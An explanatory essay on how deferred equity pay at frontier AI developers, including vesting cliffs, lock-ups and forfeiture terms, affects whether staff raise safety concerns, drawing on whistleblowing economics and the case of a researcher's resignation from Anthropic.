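# Deferred pay and raising safety concerns at frontier AI developers

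## Pay at AI developers and the ways staff raise safety concerns

Deferred compensation is pay that an employer awards now but the employee receives, or can count on keeping, only later. Banks use it partly because regulators require it. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in Europe and elsewhere told banks to hold back part of the pay of "material risk-takers", employees whose work can significantly affect a bank's risk. A trader who can still lose last year's bonus has a reason to avoid trades that look good today but could go wrong in three years.

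Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also defer staff pay, but they do it to keep scarce researchers and engineers. OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals pay these staff heavily in company equity, which arrives over several years, and those who leave lose the part they have not yet earned. This delay may work against safety. An employee who believes the company is about to release a dangerous model, and who has a few million dollars of equity still to come, has a reason to say nothing, because they could lose their job and the unearned equity by speaking up. The bank rules target people who take risks, whereas an AI developer's employee with deferred equity may only have noticed a risk that someone else is taking.

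Safety speech means raising a safety concern about one's employer internally, to a government body, to an outside evaluator or in public. Equity could discourage safety speech if staff might lose their equity for speaking up. It could also encourage it, since shareholders lose money if an accident ruins the company. Which effect is stronger depends on how much equity a person holds, how much of it they could still lose, and who decides whether they lose it.

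### What a pay package contains

A typical pay package combines a salary, equity and sometimes a bonus. At OpenAI the equity comes on top of high base salaries, according to the business news site CTech, and some researchers and engineers there have also received one-time bonuses of several million dollars. Employees can keep their salary as soon as it is paid, but they have to wait for their equity to vest.

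Vesting is the process by which promised equity becomes the employee's own, usually in steps over several years of service. A cliff is an initial period in which nothing vests. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the standard start-up grant as vesting over four years, with the first 25% vesting at the end of a one-year cliff. The rest usually vests monthly or quarterly.

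In a hypothetical case, a researcher joins an AI developer with a grant of 4,800 shares, each worth $500 on the day she starts, for a total of $2.4 million. Her grant follows the standard schedule, with 100 shares vesting each month after the cliff.

| Time since joining | Vested shares | Unvested shares | Unvested value at $500 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 0 | 4,800 | $2.4 million |
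| 12 months | 1,200 | 3,600 | $1.8 million |
| 18 months | 1,800 | 3,000 | $1.5 million |
| 36 months | 3,600 | 1,200 | $0.6 million |
| 48 months | 4,800 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes a flat share price, but AI developers' share prices have not been flat recently. If the price doubles by month 18, her 3,000 unvested shares are worth $3 million, which is more than the whole grant was worth when she joined, even though over a third of it has already vested. Many technology companies also make new grants every year or so, each with its own vesting schedule, so a long-serving employee may always have some unvested shares.

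OpenAI departed from the standard in December 2025 by dropping its vesting cliff (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*), so new employees there do not face the first year without vesting shown in the table.

### RSUs, options and profit participation units

"Shares" is a loose term in the table. Before vesting, and sometimes long after, the researcher holds one of several kinds of promise.

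A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of a share, which the company delivers once the employee has completed the required service and any other condition is met. Private companies often require that the company first list on a stock market or find a buyer. On those terms, the researcher at month 18 has completed the service for 1,800 units but does not yet own any shares. She pays nothing for an RSU, so it keeps some value for as long as the share does.

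A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed on the day of the grant. Suppose her 4,800 units were options with a price of $500. If the share rises to $800, each option gains her $300; if it falls to $400, she would lose money by exercising the option. Options also make leaving more awkward, because companies commonly give leavers about 90 days to exercise vested options before they lapse. With 1,800 vested options, she would need $900,000, plus any tax, to buy shares she might be unable to sell.

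For years, OpenAI gave staff profit participation units (PPUs), its own form of equity-like claim on future profits, instead of ordinary shares. A non-profit controlled the company and capped what investors could earn. In practice, a PPU was worth whatever investors would pay for it when OpenAI arranged a sale. The company restructured in October 2025 and now has ordinary stock.

### Turning equity into cash

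Holders of vested equity in a private company generally cannot sell it without the company's consent. Most get the chance to sell in a tender offer, an organised sale of staff shares to investors. The company usually sets the price, the dates, who may take part and how much each person may sell. If it capped sales at 20% of vested holdings, the researcher at month 18 could sell 360 shares for $180,000 and would have to wait for another offer to sell more.

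Staff at the leading AI developers have had more chances to sell their shares than staff at most private companies. Walker says OpenAI was able to drop its vesting cliff partly because its equity was more liquid than that of ordinary start-ups and even much larger private companies. At Anthropic, some employees sold part of their shares privately to investors before the company listed, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

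A listing gives the shares a public price, but staff can rarely sell everything on the first day. A lock-up bars insiders from selling for a period after the listing, commonly six months. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, staged the end of its lock-up. Current and former staff, and directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of that group's locked-up securities from the first trading day. Further release dates followed 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) records that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed two days later at $88.30. Anyone whose shares were still locked up could not sell them during the fall.

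A lock-up also gives staff less reason to stay than vesting does. If the researcher resigns during a lock-up, she keeps her vested shares and can sell them later, whereas she loses any shares that haven't vested when she resigns.

### Losing equity

Forfeiture is the loss of promised or held equity under a term of the contract. Under almost every grant, staff who leave forfeit their unvested shares. If the researcher leaves at month 18, she loses her 3,000 unvested shares, and it usually makes no difference whether she resigned or the company dismissed her. Some contracts extend forfeiture to vested equity. OpenAI's exit papers did so until 2024 for leavers who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the employer.

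Malus and clawback are terms from bank pay. Malus means cutting or cancelling deferred pay before it vests or is paid. Clawback means recovering pay afterwards. Suppose the researcher's employer discovers at month 18 that she hid a failed safety test. Under a malus term, it could cancel some of her 3,000 unvested shares, which requires little more than a decision. Under a clawback term, it could demand the return of the 1,800 shares that had vested, or their value, but it would have to recover money she may have spent or paid tax on.

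Ordinary forfeiture depends on whether an employee was still employed on the vesting date. Malus and clawback require someone to judge her conduct, or at least to decide that an event such as a large loss justifies taking the pay. Banks have these rules so that someone will make that judgement. At an AI developer, the managers who make it could be the same people whose decisions she has just complained about.

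### How much equity is at stake

OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 people in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. That is consistent with Nusca's report that OpenAI expected to spend about $6 billion on stock pay that year.

Anthropic's filings for its listing show $1.07 billion of stock-based compensation in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of that quarter, so the average was roughly $200,000 each for three months, or $800,000 at an annual rate. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated from the prospectus that total pay averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the same quarter.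 Equity therefore made up roughly three-fifths of total pay.

Anthropic's unrecognised RSU cost, reported in the same filings, matters more for whether staff raise safety concerns. It was $32.3 billion at the end of September 2026, or about $6.1 million per employee. A company recognises the cost of an RSU as the employee works through the vesting period and any other conditions are met, so this figure roughly measures the equity that staff had not yet secured.

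The amount is large partly because the workforce is new. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to more than five times as many by 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). At least four in five of its staff had therefore worked there for less than 21 months. On a standard four-year schedule, less than half of their first grant would have vested.

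Neither company's average describes a typical employee, because early joiners and star researchers raise it. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year. Accounting cost is a poor guide to what people believe they own, because it values an RSU at the share price on the day of the grant. After the listing, Anthropic's staff reportedly held equity with a market value of $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*).

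### The forms of safety speech

At month 18, the researcher in the earlier example has 1,800 vested shares and 3,000 unvested. She learns that her company tested an early version of a new model for dangerous capabilities, has since trained the model further, and plans to release the later version without repeating the tests. She can respond in several ways, some of which put her pay at much greater risk than others.

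An employee can report a concern internally, to her manager, a safety team, an anonymous reporting line or the board. She stays in her job while doing so, and these reports are routine for people who test models. A report becomes risky when it could interfere with something senior people want, such as a launch date. The company also controls what happens next, including whether anyone outside hears of the problem.

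She can report to a government body, such as a regulator, a prosecutor, a legislator's office or a public institute that tests AI models. She can also do this without resigning, and if the agency keeps her name confidential, her employer may never learn who spoke. A more likely difficulty is that releasing a model on old test results may break no law, in which case the agency may have no power to act and she may have less legal protection.

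Contact with outside evaluators is more specific to AI. Developers give independent organisations, such as Apollo Research and METR, access to some models to look for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. If the researcher's job includes working with the evaluator, she can tell its staff in a routine meeting which version they have tested. If it does not, telling them may breach her confidentiality agreement and give the company grounds to dismiss her. The evaluator is also in a difficult position, because it often depends on the developer for access and may have signed a confidentiality agreement of its own.

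Employees can in principle make a public statement in an article, post or interview and keep their jobs. But a named employee who publicly accuses the company of cutting corners on safety cannot expect to stay for long unless the company tolerates open criticism or is restrained by law. Anonymity offers some protection, and in June 2024 several current OpenAI employees anonymously signed an open letter on the right to warn about AI risks. Staying anonymous is harder when making a specific allegation than when supporting a general demand, because only a handful of colleagues may have known the details.

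Resigning with a statement is the only way to raise concerns that necessarily ends the job. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Resigning makes a warning unusually credible, because everyone can see that the speaker has given something up. The researcher would lose her 3,000 unvested shares, worth $1.5 million at the original share price, whether or not anyone listens. After she leaves, the company can no longer use future vesting to influence what she says. But she still has 1,800 vested shares, and if the company is private she may need its permission to sell them.

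## What speaking up can cost an employee

A simple formula adds up what an employee with equity can expect to lose by raising a safety concern:

cost = pU + cV + dH

U is the employee's unvested equity, and p is the added chance that she loses her job because she spoke up. V is the vested equity that a contract lets her keep only if she stays silent, and c is the chance that the company enforces that condition. H is all her equity, vested and unvested, and d is the fraction of its value lost because of the disclosure.

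A senior colleague of the researcher in the earlier example has $2 million of unvested equity and $3 million of vested equity. Her contract makes all of the vested equity conditional on her silence. She estimates p at 20%, c at 50% and d at 1%.

| Term | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity (pU) | 20% of $2 million | $0.4 million |
| Conditional vested equity (cV) | 50% of $3 million | $1.5 million |
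| Fall in value (dH) | 1% of $5 million | $0.05 million |
| Total | | $1.95 million |

The condition on vested equity accounts for more than three-quarters of the $1.95 million total. Without it, the cost falls to $0.45 million. Her chance of dismissal would have to rise from 20% to 95% for unvested equity alone to bring the cost back to $1.95 million. So a contract term that the company may never use can matter to her about as much as near-certain dismissal.

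These figures are invented, but a p of 20% is plausible. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, studied up to 1,168 whistleblowers who had sued under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government. Employees said that the firm had fired them in more than a third of cases, and that it had retaliated in some way in all but 21%. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, found unjust dismissal in 20–30% of cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers. Neither sample includes the many people who told a manager about a problem and saw it fixed, so both probably overstate p for a routine internal report.

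The employee acts on her own estimates of p and c, which may be well above the true values. Reassurance from the company does not necessarily lower them. The American Accounting Association publicised an experiment in which explicit assurances against retaliation had the opposite of their intended effect. The expected cost also understates the threat to someone with most of her wealth in one company, since most people would find a 50% chance of losing $3 million worse than a certain loss of $1.5 million.

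### How the cost varies with the kind of report

An internal report usually has a low p, because the employee is doing something the company says it wants. It doesn't break any promise to stay silent publicly, so c is close to zero. Investors don't hear about it, so d is also close to zero, unless the report delays a launch and the delay lowers the company's value. A public statement under the employee's name raises all three. The table gives illustrative values for the same colleague.

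| Form of safety speech | p | c | d | Cost by the formula | Cost without double-counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | 5% | 0% | 0% | $0.10 million | $0.10 million |
| Public statement while employed | 80% | 50% | 3% | $3.25 million | $3.16 million |
| Resignation with a public statement | 100% | 50% | 3% | $3.65 million | $3.55 million |

The last column corrects a flaw in the formula. H includes U and V, but equity that she has already lost cannot also fall in price. The fall should apply only to the equity she can expect to keep:

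cost = pU + cV + d(H − pU − cV)

In the first example, the correction lowers the cost from $1.95 million to $1.931 million. The correction matters more when a disclosure is likely to cost her most of her equity and also changes the equity's price a lot.

Reports to a government body or an outside evaluator fall between an internal report and a public statement. If an agency keeps the employee's name confidential, p may be no higher than for an internal report. Reporting to an evaluator may breach a confidentiality agreement, which raises p, and also raises c if the company has tied vested equity to confidentiality.

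The terms also depend on each other. If the condition on vested equity is in the papers that staff sign when they leave, an employee faces it only after she resigns or the company dismisses her. In that case, anything that raises p also raises c.

The formula also counts unvested equity as a pure loss, although a rival that hires the employee will normally offer her a grant of its own. If she loses $2 million and the rival gives her $1.5 million on a similar schedule, she is only $0.5 million worse off. This offset depends on the rival still wanting to hire her after she has spoken up, and on her old shares not having risen sharply since they were granted.

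### Equity as a reason to speak

Long-held equity gives staff a financial stake in preventing a disaster. Suppose an employee with $5 million in equity believes that reporting a safety concern would lower the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points, and that such an accident would halve the company's value. Her report would then save her an expected $50,000 (2% of $2.5 million). That would offset an expected $50,000 loss from the disclosure pushing down the share price.

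The benefit of making an accident less likely does not come close to offsetting what the employee stands to lose by reporting. Her report would have to cut the chance of the accident by 18 percentage points to outweigh a cost of $0.45 million. To outweigh $1.95 million, it would have to cut the chance by 78 points, which very few reports by one person could do.

This stake also depends on when she can sell. If she expects to sell in a tender offer next spring, an accident three years from now will cost her little. A successful launch would raise the value of her equity and everyone else's. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites work by Balafoutas and colleagues on groups behaving dishonestly when their members share a reward, and suggests that deploying a model or raising the company's market value could act as such a reward. Whether ownership makes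 staff more or less willing to report is partly an empirical question, and studies of stock options and whistleblowing have examined it directly. But even a shareholder who never sells loses money only through harm to the company, and an accident that mostly hurts outsiders may barely move the share price.

### Deferred pay as a bond

Economists have long seen deferred pay as a way to keep employees honest. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered officials, such as police officers, whom criminals might bribe. The economist Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out a simple version of their model. An official earns a wage w, could earn v in another job, and receives the offer of a bribe b. If she takes it, her employer catches her with probability q and she falls back to v. Otherwise she keeps both the wage and the bribe. Honesty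 and corruption pay equally well when

w = qv + (1 − q)(w + b)

which rearranges to

w − v = b(1 − q)/q

To deter an official from taking a $10,000 bribe when the chance of detection is 25%, her job has to pay $30,000 more than the alternative. If the chance is only 10%, it has to pay $90,000 more. Becker and Stigler suggested that the employer could recover this premium by charging an entry fee for the job. The fee works as a bond, which the official gets back through her higher wage only while she keeps the job.

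In 1979 the labour economist Edward Lazear argued that deferred wages could have a similar effect to charging people to start work, which few employers do. The firm pays staff less than they produce early in their careers and more later, so anyone it dismisses for misconduct loses the later pay. Akerlof and Katz (1988), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, describe the accumulated deferred pay as a trust fund that the firm holds for the worker. The fund deters shirking when it is at least as large as the gain from shirking divided by the chance of detection. If a worker would gain $50,000 by shirking and has a 10% chance of being caught, the fund must hold at least $500,000.

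Akerlof and Katz also found a weakness in deferred wages. A new employee has built up almost nothing in the fund, so the threat of losing it does not deter her. An equity grant avoids this problem because the employee has something to lose from the start. The researcher in the earlier example had her whole grant at stake on the day she joined.

This reasoning assumes that the employer takes the bond only from people who have misbehaved. Akerlof and Katz state the assumption: "Workers are never dismissed unless caught shirking." Olken notes that in practice high entry fees would encourage the state to fire workers without cause. The assumption is even less likely to hold for safety reports, because an employer may sincerely regard a report as disloyal or as a breach of confidentiality. If the employer decides what counts as misconduct, the equity that was supposed to deter a cover-up also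 deters the person who would expose it, and this deterrent is pU in the cost formula.

The bond may even deter reporting more strongly than it deters misconduct. Suppose a manager can gain $1 million by hiding a failed safety test. A $2 million bond stops him only if his chance of losing it is at least 50%. The employee who reports him usually gains no money by doing so, so a 20% chance of losing an equal bond leaves her with an expected loss of $400,000.

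Deferred pay may keep employees quiet even if the employer never dismisses anyone. In Becker and Stigler's model, a larger bond allows the employer to check less often, because the rare person it catches loses so much. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* discusses an extreme form of this logic, the theoretical case for very severe penalties for employees who steal. Applied to safety concerns, the logic means that a company's clean record on dismissals is weak evidence that its staff feel free to speak, since they may be quiet because they have so much to lose.

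A company's reputation limits how far it can abuse its control over deferred pay. A developer that takes equity from honest staff will struggle to hire scarce researchers once they hear about it. A non-disparagement agreement weakens that limit because the people who could warn those researchers have promised not to criticize the company.

### Evidence that the cost of retaliation changes behaviour

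If the formula is roughly right, people should report more when losing a job costs them less. Heese and Perez-Cavazos (2021) tested this in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*. They examined how large increases in US unemployment insurance, which pays workers who lose their jobs while they look for new ones, affected the number of safety complaints that employees at individual facilities filed with the regulator. These increases make dismissal less costly, but there is no obvious reason for them to make a particular factory more dangerous.

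Employees filed more complaints when benefits rose. Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints were valid. The effects were concentrated in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where Heese and Perez-Cavazos expected retaliation to be more likely.

Some of the complaints may have arisen because generous unemployment benefits made staff careless, which created new hazards. *Unemployment Insurance as a Worker Indiscipline Device?* matched changes in how long US states paid benefits during the Great Recession with scanner data from supermarket cashiers, and found that cashiers became modestly less productive when benefits were more generous. That supports the idea of a job as a bond, but it also makes carelessness a plausible rival explanation. The pattern across firms does not fully rule out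 this explanation, because weak monitoring would encourage carelessness as well as retaliation.

Research on sexual harassment avoids this problem, because victims do not cause harassment by working less hard. In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2021) studied charges that workers filed with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. After North Carolina cut its unemployment insurance programme by 50%, the selectivity of harassment charges, meaning the degree to which victims report only stronger cases, rose by more than 30%. Dahl and Knepper infer that more victims with weaker cases stayed silent. Selectivity also rose with the unemployment rate, especially in workplaces with a higher share of male managers, which fits their view that employers use the threat of dismissal to keep victims quiet.

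Money can also encourage people to report. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that whistleblowers filed more False Claims Act lawsuits after appeals court decisions increased the financial incentives to do so. Legal remedies that make retaliation harder can also affect more than the people they protect. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) linked such remedies to a substantial fall in injuries.

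None of these studies involved people with millions of dollars in equity. Unemployment benefits replace part of a wage for a limited time, so even a large increase in them is far smaller than the sums in the worked example. But someone who needs next month's wages may react more strongly to a few thousand dollars than a wealthy researcher would to a few hundred thousand. The studies are good evidence for the direction of the effect, but weak evidence for how much speech a given amount of unvested equity suppresses.

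### What the formula leaves out

The career damage from speaking up can last longer than a vesting schedule. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with similar people at the same firms and found that one, five and ten years after filing their lawsuits, the whistleblowers had incomes 7.3% to 8.6% lower. The estimate is rough because it is based on the median income of their neighbourhoods. Rank-and-file employees accounted for most of the loss, while middle and senior managers did not appear to lose much.

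An employee on Anthropic's average total pay, about $1.3 million a year by Kabir's calculation, would lose about $100,000 a year if her pay fell by 8%. Within five years, the total would exceed the $0.4 million expected loss on unvested equity in the example. Beri and Baker argue that AI whistleblowers may lose a lot because they have lucrative careers and work in a relatively tight-knit industry. However, among the whistleblowers whose career profiles Dey and colleagues could follow, 52% moved to a job at least as good as the one they had left.

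Loyalty to colleagues is harder to value in dollars, but equity makes it matter more. In the example, a 1% fall in the share price costs the employee $50,000. Anthropic's staff together reportedly held $232 billion of equity after the listing, so the same fall would cost them about $2.3 billion. She might readily accept her own loss but hesitate to impose losses on her colleagues. Beri and Baker found that social consequences, such as losing standing in a workplace that discourages whistleblowing, counted against speaking up in 47–77% of their cases.

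Colleagues also affect whether a report succeeds, since they can confirm it or stay silent. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models this problem in Britain's National Health Service. In the model, protecting the whistleblower's own job has no effect on whether colleagues support her. But the more power managers have over colleagues' careers, the less implicated in the wrongdoing those colleagues need to be before they all withhold support. If this carries over to AI developers, lowering p for one employee would not weaken her colleagues' reasons for withholding support.

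Moral motives can lead employees to speak up despite the cost. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample appeared to have some moral motive, compared with 27% who had a financial one. But the sample includes only people who spoke up successfully, not those who kept quiet to protect their pay, so it can't show how much equity matters. The formula is still useful for people who act on conscience, because it shows how strongly they have to feel before they will accept the cost.

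Finally, an employee may doubt that speaking up will help. Beri and Baker found a lack of trust that anyone would act in 40–83% of their cases; the range is wide because sources often did not mention it. The doubt is often reasonable. Whistleblowers in the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied said that firms typically ignored the problem and opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases. Uncertainty about whether regulators will look into a tip also discourages employees, and regulators increasingly issue press releases to address it, according to *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025).

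Suppose an employee would give up $1 million to see a safety problem fixed, and speaking up would cost her $450,000. If she thinks a report has a 10% chance of getting the problem fixed, it is worth $100,000 to her and she stays silent. If she thinks the chance is 60%, it is worth $600,000 and she speaks up, even though her pay is the same in both cases.

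## Vesting schedules and cliffs

An employee's unvested equity, U in the cost formula, changes every month. The vesting schedule determines how quickly it shrinks, and the cliff matters most for new staff.

### A four-year grant month by month

The researcher in the earlier example has a grant of 4,800 shares worth $500 each. Without a cliff, 100 shares, worth $50,000, vest every month from the first month. With a six-month cliff, she gets nothing for five months, then 600 shares at once, then 100 a month. With a twelve-month cliff, she gets nothing until month 12, when 1,200 shares vest at once. From then on, she has the same number of vested shares under all three schedules.

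The table shows how much unvested equity she loses if she resigns or the company dismisses her, assuming that the share price stays flat.

| Months of service | Twelve-month cliff | Six-month cliff | No cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2.40 million | $2.40 million | $2.20 million |
| 5 | $2.40 million | $2.40 million | $2.15 million |
| 6 | $2.40 million | $2.10 million | $2.10 million |
| 11 | $2.40 million | $1.85 million | $1.85 million |
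| 12 | $1.80 million | $1.80 million | $1.80 million |
| 24 | $1.20 million | $1.20 million | $1.20 million |
| 30 | $0.90 million | $0.90 million | $0.90 million |
| 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a twelve-month cliff, she keeps $200,000 if she leaves at month 4 and $550,000 if she leaves at month 11. That is real protection for a new employee, but she would still lose $1.85 million, or 77% of the grant, by leaving at month 11. If she leaves at month 30, she loses $900,000 with or without the cliff.

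These sums mix pay for work she has done with pay for work she hasn't. If she leaves at month 4, she has worked 4 of the 48 months, so a cliff costs her $200,000 that she has arguably earned. The other $2.2 million would have paid her for the next 44 months, when she could be earning something elsewhere. At month 30, the whole $900,000 is pay for future work. It gives her a reason to stay only to the extent that it exceeds what she could earn in another job, so a rising share price matters a lot. If the price has tripled, staying brings her $150,000 of shares a month instead of $50,000.

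A cliff also gives an employee a reason to postpone a warning. Suppose a public statement carries an 80% chance of dismissal. With a twelve-month cliff, she would expect to lose $1.92 million in unvested equity by speaking at month 11 and $1.44 million by speaking a month later, so waiting saves her $480,000. Without a cliff, waiting that month saves her $40,000. If the company plans to release the model in three weeks, a warning delayed by a month would come too late to affect the release.

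The employer has a matching incentive, because it keeps 1,200 shares worth $600,000 if it dismisses her at month 11 instead of month 12. It may never act on that incentive, but a new employee whose manager already finds her difficult has some reason to worry about being dismissed before the cliff.

### Why OpenAI and xAI changed their cliffs

OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025, and xAI made a similar change that summer. In December OpenAI told staff it would drop the remaining six months, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

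For an employee on the example grant, the April change protected up to $550,000, the amount she would otherwise lose by leaving at month 11. The December change protected at most $250,000, the amount she would otherwise lose by leaving at month 5.

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, reportedly told staff that the December change would encourage new employees to take risks without fearing that the company would let them go before their first equity vested. Nusca attributes the changes to competition for AI researchers, which had given them more power. Both explanations can be true, since a grant that starts vesting immediately is also more attractive to recruits.

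Simo was probably thinking of ambitious projects that might fail, but the reasoning also applies to raising safety concerns, because it depends on what an employee loses if the company dismisses her for any reason. A tester who argues in her fourth month that a launch should wait now has $200,000 of vested equity that she could have lost under a cliff.

But the same reasoning applies to the rest of the grant. If the prospect of losing $200,000 makes new staff timid, the prospect of losing the other $2.2 million should too. OpenAI could fairly reply that no company pays people in advance for four years of work. That is a good reason to keep vesting, but the tester would be just as cautious.

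Dropping the cliff also does not lower the chance of dismissal. A manager who has asked for bold projects will probably forgive one that fails, but may be less forgiving of an employee who delays a launch. At an 80% chance of dismissal, removing a twelve-month cliff lowers the expected cost of speaking up at month 4 by 8%, from $1.92 million to $1.76 million. Keeping the cliff but lowering the chance of dismissal to 40% would halve the expected cost to $0.96 million.

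### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, before any of his equity there had vested. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build AI that could improve itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

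Coxon explained his finances the next day in an interview with Axios, which Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He had been at Anthropic for four months, but staff had to stay six months for their stock to vest, so he left with no Anthropic equity. He still had equity in OpenAI. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

Mills does not give the size of his grant. Under the example grant with a six-month cliff, someone who left when he did would forfeit all $2.4 million. Staying another two months would have secured only $300,000 of that, because the rest was pay for years he had decided not to work. His six months would have ended in early November. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public document for its planned listing, on 26 October, seven weeks after he left. If he had stayed two more months, he would have had shares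 in a company preparing to list, although a lock-up might have stopped him from selling most of them at first.

Coxon's OpenAI equity made the sacrifice easier to bear, since he was not giving up all his wealth in AI companies. It also gave him a continuing interest in the value of one of the two companies he criticised. Some sceptics think warnings about dangerous AI are a way to make the products look powerful, and Coxon denied that his was a "marketing stunt". His lack of Anthropic equity supports that denial for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, although public criticism seems unlikely to raise the value of OpenAI's shares.

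Vested equity in a private company is also not equivalent to cash. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) profiled another former OpenAI researcher, who had $700,000 of equity that he considered overvalued.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This seems to conflict with his post, which accused the company of already acting irresponsibly. The two statements are consistent if he thought that joining the race was itself irresponsible, even for a company that had so far followed its own safety procedures. On that reading, though, his resignation was a warning about the company's direction. An employee who wants to disclose a failed safety test she has seen has something more specific to report, and her employer may have more reason to stop her.

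The public dispute was about racing and did not address Coxon's account of his service and equity, which rests on what he told Axios. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" but published a plan to keep building.

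Coxon set out the disagreement a week later in a Q&A on X, which the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 covered in *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026). He said that Anthropic's leaders had largely started the latest race towards self-improving AI because they believed it was inevitable. He also thought they were too suspicious of the Chinese and US governments to believe negotiations could work. Amodei had recently told CNN that if Anthropic moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology.

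Hubinger's reply shows that current Anthropic employees could agree with a damning public criticism. Huamani counted two who did. They may have judged that the company tolerated this kind of general argument, and that their unvested equity was therefore at little risk. It is less clear whether the company would also tolerate a named employee publishing the results of a confidential test.

### The people observers do not see

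Coxon's case shows that a cliff two months away does not stop everyone from raising safety concerns. It does not show that cliffs rarely stop people, because employees who keep quiet to protect their equity do not give interviews about it.

Suppose that 100 employees, all four months into jobs with a six-month cliff, come to share Coxon's view. Five resign at once and say why, giving up their whole grant. Another 20 wait two months for their first shares and then leave, some with a public statement and some without. The other 75 stay and say nothing. Equity may have delayed or silenced most of these 95, although some of them may have stayed because they liked the work or thought they could do more good inside. But in the first two months journalists can interview only the five who resigned, so equity appears not to have stopped anyone from leaving or speaking.

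The public cases are therefore a poor guide to how often equity keeps people quiet, because they over-represent people who care unusually strongly about the issue and people who can afford the loss. Coxon may have been both. The same bias applies to Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known partly because he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers.

Mills notes that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. This timing is consistent with people waiting for vesting dates, but it would also be expected if they didn't wait, since someone who has worked at a company for years has had more time to become alarmed and will have vested equity anyway. Any who had newer grants that were still vesting also gave up some unvested shares when they left.

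Companies' own records could help separate these explanations. If OpenAI's cliff kept people from leaving, resignations should have clustered just after month 12 for staff on the old schedule and just after month 6 for those who joined under the shorter one, with no such cluster for staff who joined without a cliff. This pattern would include people who left for any reason, such as boredom, so a researcher would also have to check whether the resignations of people who later criticized the company clustered more than those of other leavers. There may be too few critics to tell.

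### When a rival replaces lost equity

Vesting gives an employee less reason to stay if a rival offers a grant to replace the unvested pay she would lose, just as banks often replace the bonuses their recruits lose. The rival can also pay a cash signing bonus, which gives her the money sooner.

At month 30 the researcher has $900,000 of unvested shares, which would vest over the next 18 months. A rival offers her a new $2.4 million grant that vests monthly over four years with no cliff. At $50,000 a month, she would receive $900,000 from the rival in those 18 months and lose nothing by moving. If the rival's grant had a twelve-month cliff, she would receive no shares for a year, and if the job ended before then, she would have nothing to replace the shares she gave up. A developer that drops its cliff therefore makes it financially safer for employees of other developers to leave and join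 it.

A rising share price makes her more expensive to hire away. If her current employer's shares have tripled, her 1,800 unvested shares are worth $2.7 million. To match them over 18 months, the rival would have to offer a four-year grant of $7.2 million, three times the value of the grant she received when she joined. Some developers would pay that for a leading researcher but are less likely to for a policy analyst or a junior tester, who may be just as likely to notice a safety problem.

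The offer also has to survive her decision to speak. If R is the value of the replacement equity that would vest over the same period, and r is the chance that she can still get it after speaking, her expected loss after the company dismisses her is:

expected loss = U − rR

If U and R are both $900,000, an 80% chance of a replacement leaves her with an expected loss of $180,000. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is $810,000, so the rival's interest in her reduces it only slightly.

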